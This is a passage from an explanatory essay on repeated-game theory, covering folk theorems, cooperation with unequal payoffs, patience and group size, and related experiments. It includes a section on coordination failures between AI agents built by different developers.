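If every round may be followed by another, the argument has no known last round to start from. But this holds only if the players know of no upper limit on the number of rounds. Players who know that the game can't go beyond round 100 will keep if they reach that round, and cooperation unravels backward from there.

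According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible. The number is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

In some games, players can cooperate even when they know which round is last. If the stage game has a good equilibrium and a bad one, the players can agree to finish with the good one and threaten to finish with the bad one if anyone defects. Benoît and Krishna (1998) derive the folk theorems for finite and infinite games from one central result. The length of the game matters less than whether the players can threaten one another with a bad enough ending. They can't do so in the token game, because its only one-shot equilibrium is for everyone to keep.

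Uncertainty about the other players can also restore cooperation. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) tries to explain why people in experiments often cooperate for a while despite a known last round. In its first model, one player thinks there is a small probability p that the other can only play tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the opponent's previous move.

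If the other player is self-interested and defects after the doubter has cooperated, this reveals their self-interest, and both players defect for the rest of the game. While many rounds remain, a self-interested player therefore does better to keep imitating tit-for-tat. The doubter can work this out and so expects tit-for-tat behaviour whether or not the other player is self-interested, which makes cooperating worthwhile.

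In one example, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1.5 and a lone cooperator gets −1. With p = 0.1, the formula in Kreps and colleagues' proof implies that the self-interested player imitates tit-for-tat while more than 72 rounds remain. This threshold doesn't depend on the game's length, so in a game of 1,000 rounds, both players cooperate for more than 900 of them, at least in equilibria where no other equilibrium is better for both players.

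Even if both players are ordinary and both know it, the imitation can continue as long as this isn't common knowledge. One player keeps it up in the hope of deceiving the other, who pretends to be deceived because that benefits them too. Andreoni and Miller tested this reputation model directly in an experiment, reported in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, and found that it appeared to predict behaviour well.

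Fudenberg and Maskin extend the idea to more players. If each of the three token holders has a 10% chance of being committed to grim trigger, their formula gives an equilibrium in which all three contribute as long as at least 300 rounds remain. So many rounds are needed because each player counts only on the 1% chance that both others are committed.

But this doesn't explain why players would cooperate rather than do something else. Fudenberg and Maskin show that in a long enough two-player game, a small probability that a player follows the right odd strategy can support almost any individually rational outcome. If players suspect that strategy is tit-for-tat, they end up cooperating, but suspecting a different strategy can lead to a different outcome.

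### What the theorem leaves open

The folk theorem shows that patient players can cooperate, not that they will. The same three players, with the same payoffs and δ of 0.95, could share the gains equally, let A take nearly all of them, or never contribute, and the theorem does not predict which.

*Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems* (jessicata, 2023), a much-discussed post on the online forum LessWrong, gives an extreme example of this. In its dialogue, 100 prisoners each set a dial between 30 and 100, and the temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of the dials. Everyone wants it as low as possible, yet all the dials stand at 99 because the prisoners follow a rule that sets a required level for each round. The level is 100 if anyone set a dial below the required level in the previous round, and 99 otherwise.

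A prisoner who turns the dial down to 30 lowers the temperature by 0.69 degrees in that round and raises it by one degree in the next. In a round at 100, a prisoner who turns the dial down to 30 lowers the temperature by 0.7 degrees but causes another round at 100. Neither deviation benefits the prisoner if δ is at least 0.7, so the rule is a subgame perfect equilibrium. The result is also individually rational, though barely, because the other 99 can impose at most 99.3 degrees on a prisoner whose dial is at 30.

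Many readers objected that nobody would punish a person who was making everyone cooler. But in the equilibrium, prisoners have a reason to punish, because anyone who doesn't join in causes another round at 100. The objection is correct for the version in a follow-up post, *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”*, where the punishment is permanent. If the others will stay at 100 whatever happens, each prisoner does better by turning the dial down, so the threat isn't credible.

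Another reply, *Milder temperature makes a hell stable*, describes a prisoner who stays at 30 whatever the others do. The punishment is then always at its maximum, so the others have nothing more to fear and turn their dials down too. This assumes that they notice the stubborn prisoner and change their strategies, whereas a Nash equilibrium considers one player changing strategy while the others' strategies stay fixed. The post also describes a rule that is harder to break. It starts at a lower temperature and raises the required level by one degree for each person who disobeyed, so a few stubborn prisoners don't trigger the maximum punishment.

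Two prisoners acting together could do better by breaking the original rule. If they set their dials to 30 and the other 98 impose the harshest punishment by setting theirs to 100, the temperature is 98.6, which is still lower than 99. One reader therefore proposed using a solution concept that allows groups to deviate, which leaves 30 degrees as the only stable outcome, but wondered whether it was wishful thinking to choose a concept because it gives the pleasant answer.

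Allowing groups to deviate doesn't solve the general problem. Ali and Liu found that when players all want exactly the same thing, as the prisoners do, they can't deter a group by threatening one of its members. The token holders' interests differ, and if they are patient enough, they can sustain the plan that gives A 1.95 and the others 1.05 even when groups can deviate. The dial example is a poor guide to which bad outcomes to worry about, because unequal outcomes among players with different interests are much harder to rule out.

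Less patient players may need the threat of harsher punishment to sustain cooperation. A character in jessicata's dialogue concludes that punishment is useless, because harsher punishments lower the minmax payoff and so add bad equilibria without adding good ones. That is roughly right for very patient players. But at δ = 0.4, for example, grim trigger can't sustain full contribution among token holders. If sabotage cost only half a point, they could sustain it by sabotaging any deviator for one round and then returning to normal, because a defector would average 1.44 instead of 1.5.

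Which equilibrium players reach depends on where they start and how they learn. A reader of the follow-up post simulated agents that switched between four strategies for the dials, favouring those that had earned more. In all ten runs, every agent was playing 30 within 10,000 steps. But the agents began with randomly chosen strategies, so the runs don't show whether a group already following the 99-degree rule would abandon it.

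## What changes when the players want different things?

So far, the three token holders have mostly valued the pot equally. Now suppose a contributed token is worth m_i to player i, where m_i varies by player, while a kept token is still worth 1 to its owner. The values might differ because one neighbourhood uses the city-wide project more than another, or because three AI agents act for users who value it differently.

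Each player can repeat the earlier calculation for grim trigger with their own value. Keeping once gains player i 1 − m_i and costs 3m_i − 1 in every later round, so contributing is worthwhile if

δ ≥ (1 − m_i)/(2m_i).

If A values a contributed token at 0.6, B at 0.5 and C at 0.4, their thresholds are 1/3, 1/2 and 3/4. Full contribution needs all three players, so δ must be at least 3/4, the threshold for C, who values the token least. When everyone valued a token at 1/2, a δ of 1/2 was enough, even though each contributed token added the same 1.5 points to the group's total. A's higher value doesn't make up for C's lower one unless A can pay C.

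At δ = 0.7, C would rather keep its token than contribute it. A and B can't keep cooperating without C, because two contributed tokens are worth exactly 1 to B, who could get that by keeping its own token. But if players can divide their tokens, C is willing to contribute up to 93% of one, which is enough to keep A and B contributing everything.

### Letting one player give less

Now let the values be 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.3 for C. Each contributed token still produces 1.3 points in total, more than the 1 point its owner gives up. But when everyone contributes fully, C gets only 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 points, less than the 1 point it would get by keeping its token, so C won't contribute a whole token every round, however patient it is.

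Suppose A and B contribute everything and C contributes a share x. The pot holds 2 + x tokens. A and B each get 0.5(2 + x), or 1 + 0.5x. C gets 0.3(2 + x) from the pot and keeps 1 − x, for a total of 1.6 − 0.7x. Grim trigger enforces these contributions by leaving everyone with 1 in every round after a shortfall.

At δ = 0.8, a point lost in every later round counts for δ/(1 − δ) = 4 points in the current round. This gives two bounds on x.

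- **A and B.** Keeping once gains half a point and costs 0.5x in every later round. They contribute if 0.5 ≤ 4 × 0.5x, so x must be at least 0.25.
- **C.** Keeping the share x gains 0.7x and costs 0.6 − 0.7x in every later round. C contributes if 0.7x ≤ 4(0.6 − 0.7x), so x can be at most 2.4/3.5, or about 0.69.

Every x between these bounds gives a subgame perfect equilibrium, but the players don't agree about which is best.

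| C's share x | A and B, each | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.13 | 1.43 | 3.68 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 0.69 | 1.34 | 1.12 | 3.81 |

Raising x by 0.1 increases A's and B's payoffs by 0.05 each and reduces C's by 0.07. A and B therefore want the highest share that C will tolerate, while C wants the lowest share that A and B will tolerate.

For other discount factors, the bounds on the share are (1 − δ)/δ and 6δ/7. They meet at a δ of about 0.64, below which no share sustains cooperation. At δ = 0.95, the range runs from about 0.05 to 0.81. Patience therefore makes cooperation possible, but it also widens the range of shares the players can disagree about.

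### Unequal resources

Players can also differ in what they have to give. Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, study public goods games in which player i receives an endowment e_i each round and the game multiplies i's contribution by a productivity r_i before dividing the pot equally among n players. They prove that here too grim trigger sustains full contribution whenever any subgame perfect equilibrium can. It does so exactly when, for every player i who has an endowment,

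δ × (sum of r_j e_j over the other players)/n ≥ (1 − r_i/n) e_i.

The left side is the discounted value of the others' contributions to player i, and the right side is what i saves by contributing nothing. If i has a large endowment, cooperation is harder to sustain. The right side is higher because i has more to keep, and the left side is lower because the others have less to withhold in return.

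The same reasoning applies to a player who benefits less from the pot, such as C. At δ = 0.8, C's condition would be 0.8 × 0.6 ≥ 0.7e, which allows an endowment of up to 0.69 tokens. Asking C to give 0.69 of a whole token affects C's incentives in the same way as giving C only 0.69 tokens and asking for all of it.

When players are equally productive and payoffs are linear, cooperation is easiest to sustain with equal endowments. When productivities differ, unequal endowments can make cooperation easier. In one of the paper's three-player games, the productivities are 2.9, 1.5 and 1.1, and δ is 0.3. With equal endowments, the least productive player would contribute only if δ were at least 0.43. If the players instead have 60%, 25% and 15% of the total, in order of productivity, a δ of 0.3 is high enough for all three to contribute.

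Hauser and colleagues tested this with 436 participants, whom they recruited online and assigned in pairs to five treatments. Each pair played at least 20 rounds, with a 50% chance of another round each time after that, and both players saw each other's contributions. Of the pairs, 203 finished. The table lists each treatment with the threshold that the condition implies and the surplus (the gain over the initial endowments) if both players give everything.

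| Treatment | Endowments | Productivities | Lowest δ for full contribution | Greatest possible surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.25 | 60% |
| Unequal endowments | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.75 | 60% |
| Unequal productivity | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.37 | 60% |
| Aligned | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.23 | 75% |
| Misaligned | 25 and 75 | 1.9 and 1.3 | None | 45% |

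In the misaligned treatment, the richer player gets 72.5 if both give everything and 75 if neither gives anything, so this player is in C's position.

The aligned pairs produced the highest surplus of the five treatments. They contributed far more than the misaligned pairs, whose cooperation broke down quickly. Most richer players in the aligned treatment matched the proportion their partner gave, even though this meant contributing three times as many tokens. In the misaligned treatment, the richer player often matched only the number of tokens.

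Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, repeated the comparison in person with students in Beijing, as part of a study with more than 1,600 participants. The aligned pairs again had the highest surplus. But they contributed about 70% of their endowments, as did pairs in the full-equality and unequal-productivity treatments. The aligned pairs' advantage over those two therefore came mostly from the more productive player having more tokens, not from greater cooperation. In groups of four, even the misaligned groups contributed about as much as the aligned ones, but alignment still raised the surplus because each token was worth more on average.

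### Why some difference helps

Completely identical interests also cause a problem, because a credible punishment has to be worse for the offender than for the players who carry it out. The sabotage plan met this condition by giving the punishers a later bonus, but when payoffs are identical, any reward for the punishers also rewards the offender.

Fudenberg and Maskin show this with a game in which three players each choose one of two options. All three get 1 if their choices match, and all get 0 otherwise. Two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different options, so the minmax payoff is 0, and the folk theorem would allow any average payoff above that. Yet no subgame perfect equilibrium gives the players less than 1/4, however patient they are.

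The proof starts with the probability that each player chooses the first option. Two of these three probabilities must be both at least 1/2 or both at most 1/2, so two players each choose the same option with probability at least 1/2. The remaining player can choose that option too and get a match with probability at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. As in the earlier argument for a pair with identical interests, if a is the lowest equilibrium payoff, then a ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δa, so a is at least 1/4.

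No player would want the outcomes that this rules out, and the players can match in every round without threatening anyone. The problem is more serious when only some of the players have identical interests, as two AI agents do if they both maximise the same company's profit. Suppose that B and C have identical payoffs and a plan requires C to help punish B. The punishment hurts C as much as B. The plan could include a worse punishment for C if C refuses, but that would hurt B just as much and would need the same kind of enforcement.

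Fudenberg and Maskin avoid such cases by requiring the set of feasible payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players. For three players, the payoffs must fill a solid shape, not just a line or a flat sheet. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, show that a weaker condition is enough, namely that no two players have equivalent payoffs. Two players' payoffs are equivalent if one player's payoff function is a positive constant times the other's, plus another constant.

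Three players dividing a fixed prize illustrate the difference between the conditions. Their payoffs always add up to the same total, so the possible payoffs lie in a plane and fail Fudenberg and Maskin's condition. They meet the weaker condition because no two players have the same interests. That condition allows even two players whose interests are completely opposed.

Looking at pairs of players is enough because these equilibria need to deter only one player at a time. A plan must deal with an offender and then with a single player who refuses to join the punishment. If no two players have equivalent payoffs, every pair has one outcome that is better for the first player and another that is better for the second. Abreu and colleagues mix these outcomes in different proportions to build a payoff profile for each player, which that player likes less than any profile built for another player.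 After punishing an offender, the players move to the offender's profile. A player who refused to punish would get their own profile instead, which they like less.

If two players have almost the same interests, their profiles are almost equally good for both of them, so a punisher loses little by refusing to punish. The theorem still holds, but the players may need to be extremely patient.

The condition is unnecessary in some games. Abreu and colleagues prove that it is necessary when no two players can be held to their minmax payoffs at the same time. The prisoners with the temperature dials also have identical payoffs, but turning every dial to 100 holds all of them to their minmax payoffs at once. They can therefore sustain 99 degrees without rewarding anyone for punishing. Permanent keeping in the token game also holds all players to their minmax payoffs at once, so grim trigger there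 doesn't depend on the players having different interests.

### Unequal patience

Players may also discount the future differently. In the original token game, grim trigger then requires every player's δ to be at least 1/2, so whether everyone can contribute depends on the least patient player's δ.

Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, show that two players who differ in patience can both gain by trading payoffs across time, an opportunity that equally patient players don't have. The impatient player takes more at the start and the patient player takes more later.

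For example, suppose two players earn 2 points a round between them and can divide the points as they like. One has a δ of 0.5 and the other a δ of 0.9. If they split the points equally, each averages 1. If the impatient player instead takes everything for two rounds and the patient player takes everything after that, their averages are 1.5 and 1.62. Equally patient players could not both gain this way, because their averages would always add up to 2.

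From round three on, the impatient player gets nothing, so they will walk away if that gets them half a point a round. To prevent this, the plan has to give them at least 0.5 in each of those rounds, which changes the averages to about 1.63 and 1.22. Both players still do better than with an equal split, but they lose part of the gain from trade.

Lehrer and Pauzner prove that this limit is general. Many trades give both players more than their minmax payoffs on average, yet no equilibrium can sustain them, however patient the players are. After taking their share, each player must still expect enough from later rounds to keep to the plan, and this condition can fail even when the average payoff measured from the first round is high.

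### Agents with different ideas of fairness

The disagreement over C's share matters in practice when different developers build the agents. Clifton discusses this in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, a post written at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation. In his model, each developer's move is to release an agent that acts on the developer's behalf from then on. He assumes that every agent faithfully pursues its developer's goals, so any failure comes from how the agents interact.

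His example is an uneven version of Chicken, a game in which two players each choose whether to yield or hold out. Each does best by holding out while the other yields, and it is a disaster for both if neither yields. When one yields and the other holds out, the payoffs implied by Clifton's figures are these:

| | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2 yields | 5 | −1 |
| Player 1 yields | −1.5 | 2 |

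One fair arrangement is to take turns, which gives player 1 an average payoff of 1.75 and player 2 an average of 0.5. Another is to equalise the payoffs by having player 1 yield in twelve of every nineteen rounds, so that both average about 0.9. Player 2 might ask for even more, because they can hurt player 1 more than player 1 can hurt them. By the folk theorem, patient players can sustain many such arrangements.

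Suppose one developer trains agents to take turns and another trains agents to equalise payoffs. Each kind of agent does well against copies of itself. When they meet, player 1's agent holds out in half of the rounds and player 2's agent in twelve out of nineteen, so they must clash in at least 13% of rounds. Both agents are playing their part in a fair equilibrium, but the equilibria are different, so each agent may treat the clash as a violation and begin its punishment.

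The same thing can happen with C's share. Suppose that at δ = 0.8 the agents for A and B insist on 0.69, while C's agent gives 0.5, the share that makes all three payoffs equal. Everyone gets 1.25 in the first round. The agents for A and B treat C's share as a defection and respond, so everyone gets 1 in every later round. Each player averages 1.05, although under either plan C would have averaged at least 1.12 and A and B at least 1.25.

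For this reason, Clifton argues that developers can't judge whether an agent is safe by testing it on its own, because they also need to know what the other agents will accept.

People have similar difficulties. Besides the linear game, Wang and colleagues tested a threshold game, in which two players each receive a reward of 20 if their combined contributions reach a target, and nothing otherwise. In one treatment, the players had 36 and 12 tokens, and the target was 24. If they contributed equal amounts, each would give 12, which is everything the poorer player has. If they contributed equal proportions, the richer player would give 18 and the poorer one 6. Either division leaves both players better off than contributing nothing.

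Pairs with unequal endowments reached the target less often than pairs with equal ones, especially in the early rounds, when many gave too much or too little. It made no difference whether the richer player was also the more productive. Groups of four with unequal endowments had low success rates throughout the game. The participants couldn't talk to one another, so these results don't show how much talking would have helped.

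A difference between players can also make coordination easier if they can use it to decide who gets the higher payoff first. In *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, Agranov, Kim and Yariv had people play repeated coordination games with different discount factors. Even small differences significantly reduced coordination failures, because the more impatient player took the higher payoff first. That order suited both players, whereas Wang and colleagues' participants, who had unequal endowments, had two plausible rules to choose from.

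### Agreeing on a plan in advance

Developers could agree on a welfare function, a formula that scores outcomes for the whole group, and build agents that aim for the highest score and punish departures from it. Clifton mentions the sum of the payoffs and the Nash welfare, which multiplies the players' gains over what they would each get without an agreement.

But the players can then disagree about which formula to use, because different formulas favor different outcomes. If A and B give everything, a share of 0.69 for C maximizes the sum of payoffs, 0.57 maximizes the Nash welfare, and 0.5 makes the payoffs equal. In the Chicken example, the sum is highest if player 2 always yields, which gives player 2 no more than the minmax payoff. Taking turns has the highest Nash welfare of any schedule in which exactly one player yields each round.

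The Nash welfare does have one advantage for players as different as these. Doubling all of one player's payoffs, as a developer might do by measuring them in different units, doesn't change which outcome scores highest, though it can change which outcome has the highest sum or gives equal payoffs.

Agents that share a formula may still fail to coordinate, because several sets of agents can achieve the same score. For example, two agents that have agreed to take turns still need to know who yields first. If each expects the other to yield first, they will clash in every other round, starting with the first.

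Developers who can't agree on every detail could still agree on a bargaining procedure for the most dangerous encounters, specifying how to compare proposals and what happens to an agent that rejects the fairest one. This requires less of the developers than a complete plan would, and Clifton thinks it has some hope of working because both sides want to avoid a breakdown. Building a single agent together would be the most complete solution, but he doubts that anyone can count on that.

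A commenter on the post objected that developers who can coordinate this closely might as well release one agent, and that the selection problem arises only when agents don't know who they are dealing with. The commenter argued that if even one agent knew its partner, the outcome should be fairly good. Another commenter replied that there are reasons to want many agents, such as avoiding a single point of failure or a concentration of power. Developers may also be unable to agree on many of the situations their agents will meet.

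Knowing the partner prevents a breakdown in the token game. If C's agent knows that the others will insist on 0.69, it does best by giving 0.69. But C then gets 1.12 instead of 1.25, while A and B benefit from having inflexible agents. Any developer who sees this advantage has a reason to build an agent that won't compromise, and the breakdown returns when two such agents meet.

Agents may also disagree about facts that only one of them knows. In Clifton's example, one agent threatens another and may or may not have committed itself to carrying out the threat. Suppose the target would lose 10 by giving in and 100 if the threat were carried out. The target gives in only if it thinks the chance of a real commitment is above 10%. If the threatener believes that the target puts the chance at 20%, it commits itself and makes the threat. If the target actually puts the chance at 5%, it refuses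 and the threat is carried out, which is the worst result for both. In Clifton's model, this can't happen when the two agents start from the same probability, because the threatener can then predict the refusal.

Talking beforehand may not solve this, because each side can gain by misrepresenting its position. The target in this example would want to seem less worried than it is, so averaging the two agents' stated beliefs wouldn't be reliable. Clifton suggests that developers instead agree on how to calculate a probability from evidence that both agents can see.

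Players can also misstate their values, a problem Clifton sets aside. Suppose C values a contributed token at 0.5, like the others, but claims to value it at 0.3. If the group believes this and asks C for only half a token to equalise the payoffs, C actually gets 1.75 a round and the others get 1.25. If C had told the truth, all three would have contributed everything and received 1.5.

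## Why does cooperation get harder as the group grows?

Suppose the token game grows from three players to ten while Nm stays at 1.5, so that everyone still gets 1.5 when all contribute. Each player then gets 0.15 from a contributed token instead of 0.5, and the patience threshold for grim trigger rises from 0.50 to 0.63. The threshold stays below 2/3 however large the group becomes.

So impatience explains little of the difficulty. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, sees no obvious reason why cooperation should be harder in larger groups if everyone observes everything. But the threshold assumes that players are sure of one another's strategies, that nobody makes mistakes and that the same players meet in every round. These assumptions become less believable as a group grows.

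### Doubt about the other players

Suppose a player thinks that each of the others independently follows grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always keeps. The player chooses between the same two strategies.

1. Contributing in the first round costs 1 − m, whatever the others do.
2. With probability p^(N−1), all the others follow grim trigger. If the player has contributed, everyone goes on contributing and the player gets Nm in each later round instead of 1.
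3. If even one of the others always keeps, the grim-trigger players stop after the first round, and everyone gets 1 from then on.

Following grim trigger is therefore worthwhile if p^(N−1)(Nm − 1)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 − m, or

p^(N−1) ≥ (1 − δ)(1 − m)/(δ(Nm − 1)).

The table applies this at δ = 0.8, with Nm fixed at 1.5.

| Players | Patience threshold | Required chance that all the others join | Required p |
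|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.993 |

In a group of 100, a player needs only about an even chance that everyone else will join, but even that requires being 99.3% sure that each of them will.

The required p can rise even when a larger group makes cooperation more valuable. If m stays at 1/2, growing the group from three to ten raises each player's payoff from full contribution from 1.5 to 5 and lowers the patience threshold from 0.50 to 0.11. The required p still rises from 0.50 to 0.68.

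The required p depends heavily on the assumption that the other players decide independently. If the player instead thinks the others will either all join or all refuse, it is 0.43 for ten players rather than 0.91.

The calculation also assumes that a single keeper ends cooperation for good. At δ = 0.8, a group of ten could be more lenient. If nine players contribute and the tenth always keeps, each contributor gets 1.35, which is enough to make it worthwhile to keep contributing. But the keeper gets 2.35, so every player would prefer to be the one excused, and the group has to settle who that is.

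### What people do in experiments

Economists have tested the belief calculation most thoroughly with pairs of players. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In most of these experiments, participants played many repeated games in a row, so the data also show what people learn.

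The next table gives the first-round cooperation rates that their statistical model predicts for one set of payoffs. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the cooperator loses 0.5.

| Repeated game | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth | 20% | 50% | 81% |

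With these payoffs, grim trigger is an equilibrium when δ is at least 1/3. At δ = 0.5, a player should join only if p is at least 0.5, and experienced players cooperate about half the time. At δ = 0.895, a p of 0.06 is enough, and about four in five cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that a cooperative equilibrium isn't enough to make most people cooperate. Cooperation rates are high only when cooperating is worthwhile even for a player who seriously doubts the other will cooperate.

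It is hard to tell whether cooperation gets harder in larger groups because players doubt one another or because the payoffs change. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, separated the two by keeping the key payoffs the same for groups of two, three, four, six and nine. Everyone got 14 if all cooperated and 10 if all defected. In the basic version, a lone defector got 18 and a lone cooperator 6, so the patience threshold was 1/2 at every group size. The 142 participants each played 21 games, which lasted a minute on average, and could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment.

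In the sessions where participants could only cooperate or defect, cooperation averaged 57% in pairs and fell steadily with group size to 13% in groups of nine. Small groups improved with practice. Between the first seven games and the last seven, cooperation rose by 29 percentage points in pairs and by 45 in groups of three. Groups of four or more didn't learn to cooperate, and almost all their cooperation disappeared within the first minute of a game. Earlier researchers, who summarized their result as "two are few and four are many", had found much the same in laboratory experiments on competing firms.

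The belief calculation ranks these groups correctly but doesn't explain the low cooperation rates in the largest. If players can react within a tenth of a second, the interval between game updates, the required p is 0.002 for a pair and 0.45 for a group of nine. A player who thought each of the others had a 0.5 chance of joining should therefore have cooperated in every group. People react more slowly, and if they take a full second, the required p for nine players rises to 0.60.

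The participants could also see how many others were cooperating, but not which ones. They could not punish a defector without punishing the whole group, so doubt may not be the only reason the larger groups did badly.

In other sessions, participants could choose any level of cooperation between none and full. Cooperation was much lower than in the sessions with two actions, even though starting with a small contribution seems like a low-risk way to test the others. Too few people were willing to raise their contribution first and wait for the rest to follow.

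Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, tested whether people treat the other players' choices as independent. Cooperation over the course of the game fell sharply when only the group size increased, which shouldn't happen if people expect the others to act as one. When the experimenters also reduced the gain from defecting by enough to offset the added doubt about whether everyone else would cooperate, cooperation didn't change significantly. Both results fit independent beliefs, but predictions based on such beliefs were much less accurate for first-round cooperation.

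In one treatment, four people played a game in which the group succeeded if any two of them cooperated, which left open who would be excused. The participants cooperated less than in pairs where both had to cooperate, since each preferred to leave it to the others. This happened even though success should have been easier with four people available to supply the two cooperators.

Talking before the game removed most of the players' doubt about whether others would cooperate. Boczoń and colleagues let groups chat freely before playing a version in which fewer than 1% of participants initially cooperated without chat. Initial cooperation rose to 95%, and cooperation averaged 80% over the game. The effect disappeared when they lowered the value of future payoffs until cooperation was only barely an equilibrium. Chat can help a group choose a cooperative plan, but the players must still have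 a reason to follow it.

Larger groups don't always contribute less in experiments. Martínez-Martínez and Normann cite a study that compared groups of four and eight in public goods games, which are mostly studied with finite repetition. The larger groups contributed more when each token's return to each player, m, was low, and less when m was high. Adding players while holding m fixed increases the total value of each token, so the result reflects both greater doubt about other players and a higher total return from contributing.

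### Mistakes and scarce information

Even players who trust one another completely can make mistakes. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) show why this matters in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, using the example of a group that learns only one bit of information after each round. In the token game, the bit could be an announcement of whether every token is in the pot.

If nobody makes mistakes, this is enough for a group of any size, as long as δ is at least 2/3. A single keeper always changes the announcement, so the players can follow grim trigger without knowing who kept.

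Now suppose that each player has a 1% chance of doing the opposite of what they intended. A player who deliberately keeps instead of contributing changes the announcement only if all the others have contributed.

| Players | Chance that all the others contribute | Chance that a token is missing when everyone means to contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98% | 3% |
| 100 | 37% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | Over 99.99% |

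With 1,000 players, at least one token is missing in almost every round anyway, so a player who keeps their token barely changes what the others hear.

Announcing whether unusually many tokens are missing would work better. On average, ten of the 1,000 tokens go missing by mistake, and with a cutoff near ten, one player's choice decides the announcement in about one round in eight. With a million players and the best cutoff, it does so in one round in 250. In general, the chance that one player's choice decides the announcement falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of players.

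To cover every kind of announcement at once, Sugaya and Wolitzky use channel capacity, a measure from information theory. Let X be the list of what every player actually did, including mistakes, and let Y be the signal that the group receives. The mutual information

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

is the average amount by which seeing Y reduces uncertainty about X, where H measures uncertainty. The channel capacity C is the highest value that I(X;Y) can take, whatever the players do. A yes-or-no announcement has a capacity of at most one bit. A complete and accurate list of who contributed has a capacity of N bits.

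Their impossibility result puts a ceiling on the temptation that an equilibrium can overcome. Take each player's largest possible gain from changing actions in one round of typical play, and average it over the group. In every Nash equilibrium, this average is at most

K√(δC/((1 − δ)N)),

where K depends on how often players make mistakes and how widely payoffs vary. If (1 − δ)N/C is large, the ceiling is close to zero, so the players behave almost as they would in a single round. In a large token game, a contributor could gain nearly a whole point by keeping, so hardly anyone contributes.

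When players make mistakes independently, the information the signal contains about each player's action adds up to at most C, so it averages at most C/N per player. If the signal contains little information about a player's action, that action can't change the signal much, or how the others respond to it. The proof of this second step uses a limit on incentives from an earlier paper, *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023).

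A game with continuation probability δ lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, so a group that collects C bits of information per round collects roughly C/(1 − δ) bits over the whole game. At δ = 0.8 and one bit per round, that is five bits about all the players combined. For cooperation to survive in larger groups, this total has to grow in proportion to the number of players, N.

The formula is more useful for showing how the requirement grows than for finding the largest group that can cooperate. At δ = 0.8, with one bit per round and a 10% chance of mistakes, it rules out full contribution only above two or three thousand players, but cooperation may well fail in much smaller groups.

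The ceiling also applies to an average across players, so a few players can still face strong temptations. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the example of one seller, who is tempted to supply poor quality, and many buyers, who have no reason to cheat. One bit of information about the seller per round is enough to sustain cooperation with any number of buyers.

How much information a group gets depends on what its members can observe. Online ratings provide more information as the group grows, because each new seller comes with a new rating, but a market price, the pollution level in a lake or a team's total output doesn't become more informative about individuals.

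A group can sustain cooperation without watching everyone all the time. Suppose a random audit publicly reveals each player's action with probability C/N. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that a folk theorem then holds if (1 − δ)N log N/C approaches zero. Apart from the factor log N, this matches the limit beyond which cooperation is impossible, so no other way of gathering the same amount of information could do much better. The theorem requires the group to reward or punish each player based on their own record. In a public goods game, it can do so by asking some players to contribute more often than others.

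### Why punishing everyone fails

Under grim trigger, everyone's payoff falls when anyone defects. David Hume thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a shared meadow because each knows that if he doesn't do his part, the result is "the abandoning of the whole project". He thought that a thousand people could not reach such an agreement. Sugaya and Wolitzky give a mathematical version of this claim.

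Under the best collective punishment, everyone suffers if the number of contributors falls below a cutoff. Let q be the probability that one player's choice decides whether the group meets the cutoff, f the probability that the group fails by accident, and L the total that each player loses in later rounds after a failure.

1. To deter a player who would gain g by keeping, qL must be at least g.
2. Accidental punishments can't cost more than cooperation is worth. If cooperation adds s to each player's payoff per round, fL can be at most s.
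3. Together, these conditions require q/f to be at least g/s, which is about 2 in a large token game.

If the cutoff is close to the usual number of contributions, the group fails often, and f is much larger than q. Lowering the cutoff raises q/f but makes q tiny, so L must be enormous to deter anyone. Players can lose that much only if the game will last an extremely long time.

The next table shows how long the token game must last for everyone to contribute under the best cutoff. Nm is 1.5, and players make mistakes 1% of the time. Everyone sees every action, and players punish by keeping their tokens for the rest of the game.

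| Players | Missing tokens that trigger punishment | Average number of rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 3 | About 90 |
| 1,000 | 31 | About 250 million |

The players in this example already see everything, so better information wouldn't help. If their payoffs all rise and fall together, the required length grows almost exponentially with the size of the group, N. If players with this much information punish individuals instead, it's enough for the length to grow faster than the logarithm of N.

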